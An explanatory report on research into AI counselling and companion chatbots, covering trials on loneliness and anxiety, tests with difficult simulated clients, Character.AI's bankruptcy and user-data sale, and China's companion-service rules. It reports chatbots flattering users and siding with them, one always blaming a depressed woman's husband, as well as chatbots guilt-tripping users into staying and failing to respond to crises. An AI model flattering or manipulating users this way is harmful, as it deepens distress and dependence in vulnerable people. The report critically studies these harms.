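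This does not establish that the model counsels better than an expert. GPT-4o's choices agreed substantially with those of licensed counsellors, but Qiu and Lan found that AI judges tend to favour longer replies. The revision had lengthened the counsellors' lines in PsyDial by about 28% compared with the original sessions, which may have helped the model trained on them. Before the revision, models trained on the rebuilt conversations clearly lost to one trained on the private originals.

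Other researchers have started to use the collection. *AROMA* (2026), a study of the roles AI plays in mental well-being support, includes 700 PsyDial conversations. Qiu and Lan recommend using AI counsellors to supplement human ones. They also suggest using the system to train novices, with one playing the client and another playing the counsellor with the system's suggestions. Both uses keep another person in the conversation, as Xiaotian did in 2021, whereas people normally talk to a companion AI alone.

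## Does emotional support from AI help or harm its users?

Chatbots designed for counselling have eased anxiety and depression in randomised trials, in one case for months. But most trials of open-ended personal conversation with chatbots have found no lasting benefit, and the largest found that it made people lonelier. Companion AI is closer to open-ended conversation than to counselling, so the good results for counselling chatbots may not apply to it.

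In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so a difference between the groups probably comes from what each group did. Many other studies compare people who chose how much to use a chatbot. A link between heavy use and loneliness in such a study could mean that the chatbot made people lonely or that lonely people talked to it more.

### Counselling chatbots

In *Self-help AI psychological counseling system based on large language models*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested their GPT-4o counsellor on 202 people from the general population, with an average age of 24. For two weeks, one group used a version with a human-like female persona, another used one with a human-like male persona, and a third used one with no human features. The control group did not use the chatbot, and it is unconfirmed whether they did another activity instead.

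The table gives the difference from the control group after two weeks, in points on each questionnaire.

| Measure | Average at the start | Female persona | Male persona | Plain chatbot | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 5.4 | −2.7 | −3.3 | −2.5 | No significant effect |
| Anxiety | 4.7 | −3.5 | −3.3 | −2.8 | Still lower in all three groups |
| Stress | 6.5 | Not significant | Not significant | −2.1 | No significant effect |
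| Loneliness | 6.8 | −3.5 | −3.9 | −1.8 | No significant effect |

The human-like versions reduced loneliness about twice as much as the plain one, which supports the idea that a companion's manner matters. But a week after the trial, average loneliness had almost returned to its starting level. Lasting relief might therefore require continued use, which could also lead to emotional dependence.

The effect on loneliness is also suspiciously large. For the human-like versions it was 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between people), and none of the larger trials described below found an effect close to that size. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, which may have influenced their answers, and 49 of the 202 had dropped out by the follow-up.

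*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and larger trial with 977 distressed university students in Israel. The researchers assigned the students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks, and followed up three months later.

Average anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 on a standard 21-point scale in the Kai group, but rose to about 8.7 both in group therapy and on the waiting list. Kai's users ended about two points better off than students on the waiting list, although more than half of that gap arose because the waiting-list students got worse. Three months later, the gap was still about two points. Kai also reduced depression compared with the waiting list, but did not clearly beat group therapy. About 36% of the students had dropped out by the last check.

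The loneliest students wrote roughly twice as much to Kai as the least lonely, and their anxiety fell more. This fits Lan's argument that a chatbot can help when nobody suitable is available. But Shoshani and colleagues used loneliness only to predict who would benefit, and did not report whether Kai made anyone less lonely.

Kai is also quite different from a companion app. It guides users through exercises from established therapies and prompts them to think about their relationships with other people. The trial excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal, and licensed clinicians review messages that suggest a risk of harm. In this respect, Kai is more like Xiaotian, which could alert a human counsellor, than like an AI character built for entertainment.

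### Everyday personal conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke and whether they talked about personal matters, then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to any of the four. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial could not establish whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

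Making an AI warmer does not seem to bring lasting benefits either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared two versions of an AI, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking version made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive during conversations, but this effect faded with repetition. After a month, that version had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small effects.

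The largest trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while another group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressed feelings and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov's (2026) *Fortune* report, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, says that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those in the conversation group found the conversations pleasant. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, making people less inclined to call a friend.

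A very small effect can be statistically significant in a sample this large, so these results establish the direction of the effect better than its practical importance. Unlike the French participants, the Israeli students were distressed and wanted help. The French trial is therefore the better test of the claim that almost everyone could use an AI to talk to, which must be true for companions to have a mass market.

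In another trial, first-year students texted every day for two weeks with either a chatbot designed as an ideal friend or a randomly chosen fellow student, while a third group kept a journal. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, a University of British Columbia news release, reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely. Yet the chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners, which is some evidence against the view that emotional intelligence is what makes an AI good company. The researchers suggest that people also need a chance to care for someone else.

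Productivity tools, like companion AI, may take the place of human contact. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for tasks. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.1 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. General well-being did not change significantly.

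### Is heavy use harmful?

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. In the Israeli trial, by contrast, students who sent Kai more messages improved more. Neither trial randomly assigned how much people used the chatbot, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, and people who find the exercises helpful may do more of them.

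Studies that follow people over time can show whether isolation or chatbot use came first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* describes a 12-month study in which people who felt emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for company four months later. After using them more, they tended to feel more isolated. Another change in their lives could still explain both the chatbot use and the isolation.

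Surveys of AI companion users suggest that isolated people are at greater risk of harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on surveys of Character.AI users taken about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, probably through reduced human contact. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions.

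There is also some evidence of benefit. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes severely lonely Chinese students who became less lonely over five months of talking to Replika. It is unconfirmed whether the researchers assigned them to the app at random. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, concludes that studies have documented dependence and loss of human contact in some groups of users, but have not measured how far companions cause these harms across the population.

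### Users who are hard to help

A chatbot that does well on average can still fail some users. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied users who give one-word answers, reject advice or hide what is really wrong. Eight experienced counsellors first played such users in conversations with eight Chinese systems, without knowing which system they were using. They found that the systems often missed indirect signs of danger, gave advice too early and agreed with the user too readily. They gave the highest overall ratings to Doubao, the only general assistant in the group.

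The researchers then built an AI client that behaved in similar ways and used it to test 17 systems on 50 cases from SimPsyDial, the collection from Lan's laboratory. Each system also talked to an ordinary, cooperative AI client about the same cases. Another AI model scored the conversations from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores with difficult clients for the strongest system, Doubao and three systems from Lan's laboratory. SimPsyBot is a model trained on SimPsyDial.

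| System | Keeping the user engaged | Improving mood | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 3.12 | 4.06 |
| Doubao | 1.42 | 1.14 | 2.32 | 3.82 |
| SimPsyBot | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 3.02 |
| PsyChat | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.62 | 2.98 |
| MeChat | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.60 | 2.90 |

GPT-5.4's score for improving mood was 69% lower than with cooperative clients, falling from about 4.9 to 1.5. A test with only cooperative clients would have made it look almost perfect. The laboratory's systems are small and several years old, so their low scores are weak evidence of what Westlake Xinchen could build today, but they do support the suspicion that SimPsyDial's simulated clients were too easy to help.

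The mood scores are low partly because, at each turn, the program controlling the AI client's emotions had a 30% chance of worsening its mood, whatever the system had said. The comparison between systems is therefore more informative than the scores themselves. The AI client also never simulated a crisis, so a safety score of 4 does not mean that a system can handle one.

Training can at least partly fix this weakness. After the researchers trained a small model on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 difficult conversations, its safety score with difficult clients rose from 3.5 to 4.0, but its score for improving mood rose only from 1.1 to 1.4.

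### Therapists' objections

Some Chinese therapists think AI should not be used in counselling at all. Chen Kehan, a Beijing therapist who has practised for 20 years, called for a ban in a social media post. She wrote that AI tells people what they want to hear even when it harms them, according to Sixth Tone's magazine feature *We Need to Talk About AI*. Chen argues that a therapist sometimes has to make clients uncomfortable so that they face what they are avoiding, whereas an AI goes along with their habits.

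One user's experience fits this objection. A woman with severe depression, whom the feature calls Xiao Yun, shared her diary with Doubao every day. It praised her constantly, and when she described arguments with her husband, it blamed him every time. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) trace such flattery to training that rewards a model for replies people perceive as warm, and warn that the flattery can reinforce false beliefs and distress.

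Chen's post drew many angry replies from people who said AI was cheap, patient and non-judgemental. Their strongest point is that many of them have no affordable alternative. Caixin reports that China has 8.6 mental health professionals per 100,000 people, compared with about 112 in Japan and 224 in Germany. Sessions can cost hundreds or thousands of yuan an hour, while an AI service is free or costs tens of yuan a month.

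For someone who cannot see a counsellor, AI should be compared with no help at all. The Israeli trial favours AI on that comparison, at least for a supervised service and people with mild symptoms. The argument is weaker when a chatbot replaces care a person already has. A young man whom Sixth Tone calls Wei Bo talked to ChatGPT for up to 12 hours a day at his lowest points. He has since stopped seeing doctors and feels he no longer needs his prescribed medication. He describes the experience as largely positive, but nobody can tell from his account whether stopping treatment was safe.

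It is unconfirmed whether Lan has publicly answered concerns about dependence or privacy. Xiaotian has crisis procedures, and Lan's laboratory removes private details from the records it publishes. These measures partly address the concerns, but neither deals with healthy users who become attached to a companion.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, an American app for talking to AI characters, is the clearest commercial case of these risks. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion, but it faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. 辛 and colleagues (2026) mention Garcia v. Character.AI and a case against OpenAI in *我们还是理性人吗？*, a Fudan University report on American policy. The OpenAI case shows that a general assistant can face the same accusation as a companion app. According to Caixin, the parents in that case allege that ChatGPT failed to start crisis measures before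 their 16-year-old son died by suicide.

The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). It is unconfirmed whether the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy.

The sale of Character.AI created a practical privacy problem because users' conversations were among the company's assets. State attorneys general objected, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company says the service will continue and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Adults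 who confided in a character may therefore find their conversations held by a company they never chose.

### China's rules for companion services

China's Interim Measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. According to a law firm's guide, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures exclude work assistants, customer service and tools that answer factual questions, unless they involve such interaction. Westlake Xinchen's emotional companionship and AI characters would probably be covered.

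It is less clear whether the rules cover general assistants. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft's impact would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version requires a safety assessment when a company adds human-like emotional features to an existing service, so the rules could apply to an assistant such as Doubao if it gained a companion mode.

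The Measures forbid companies from designing services to replace real social contact or make users addicted. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the service must remind them that they are talking to an AI, and display another reminder after every two hours of continuous use. It must also stop promptly when a user asks to leave. Fudan University cites foreign research in which chatbots made users feel guilty about ending a conversation. These rules limit the commercial advantage that supporters see in companion AI, because companies may no longer pursue loyalty by every available means. None of the trials above tested whether pop-up reminders reduce dependence.

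The rules for minors are stricter. Companies may not offer them virtual partners or virtual family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other services of this type. Providers must identify minors and give them a special mode with time limits, and parents must be able to receive safety alerts and block particular characters. A talking cartoon cat may not count as a virtual family member, but if it offered children a continuing emotional relationship, Westlake Xinchen and its investor Tom Cat would have to follow these rules.

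If a service detects a threat to someone's life, such as an intention to commit suicide, the company must do more than recommend a helpline. It must intervene and promptly notify the user's guardian or emergency contact. This requires systems to recognise danger, but the counsellors in Yang and colleagues' study found that they often missed indirect signs of it. The requirement may also discourage people who confide in a chatbot precisely because nobody they know will find out.

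Companies must let users copy and delete their conversations, and must get separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information in those conversations. Lan wanted Xiaotian to learn from more users, and a company that wanted the same for a similar product would now need this consent first.

The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan even when a violation harms someone's life or health. Authorities can also suspend a service, and app stores must check that its safety assessment is complete before listing it. For a company that has just raised several hundred million yuan, losing access to users would be much more serious than the fine.

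The Measures give special protection to minors and elderly people, but a lonely 30-year-old who talks to an AI companion every night gets only the general safeguards. The evidence suggests that isolation may matter as much as age, which supports the proposal by 董 and 汪 to consider mental state too.
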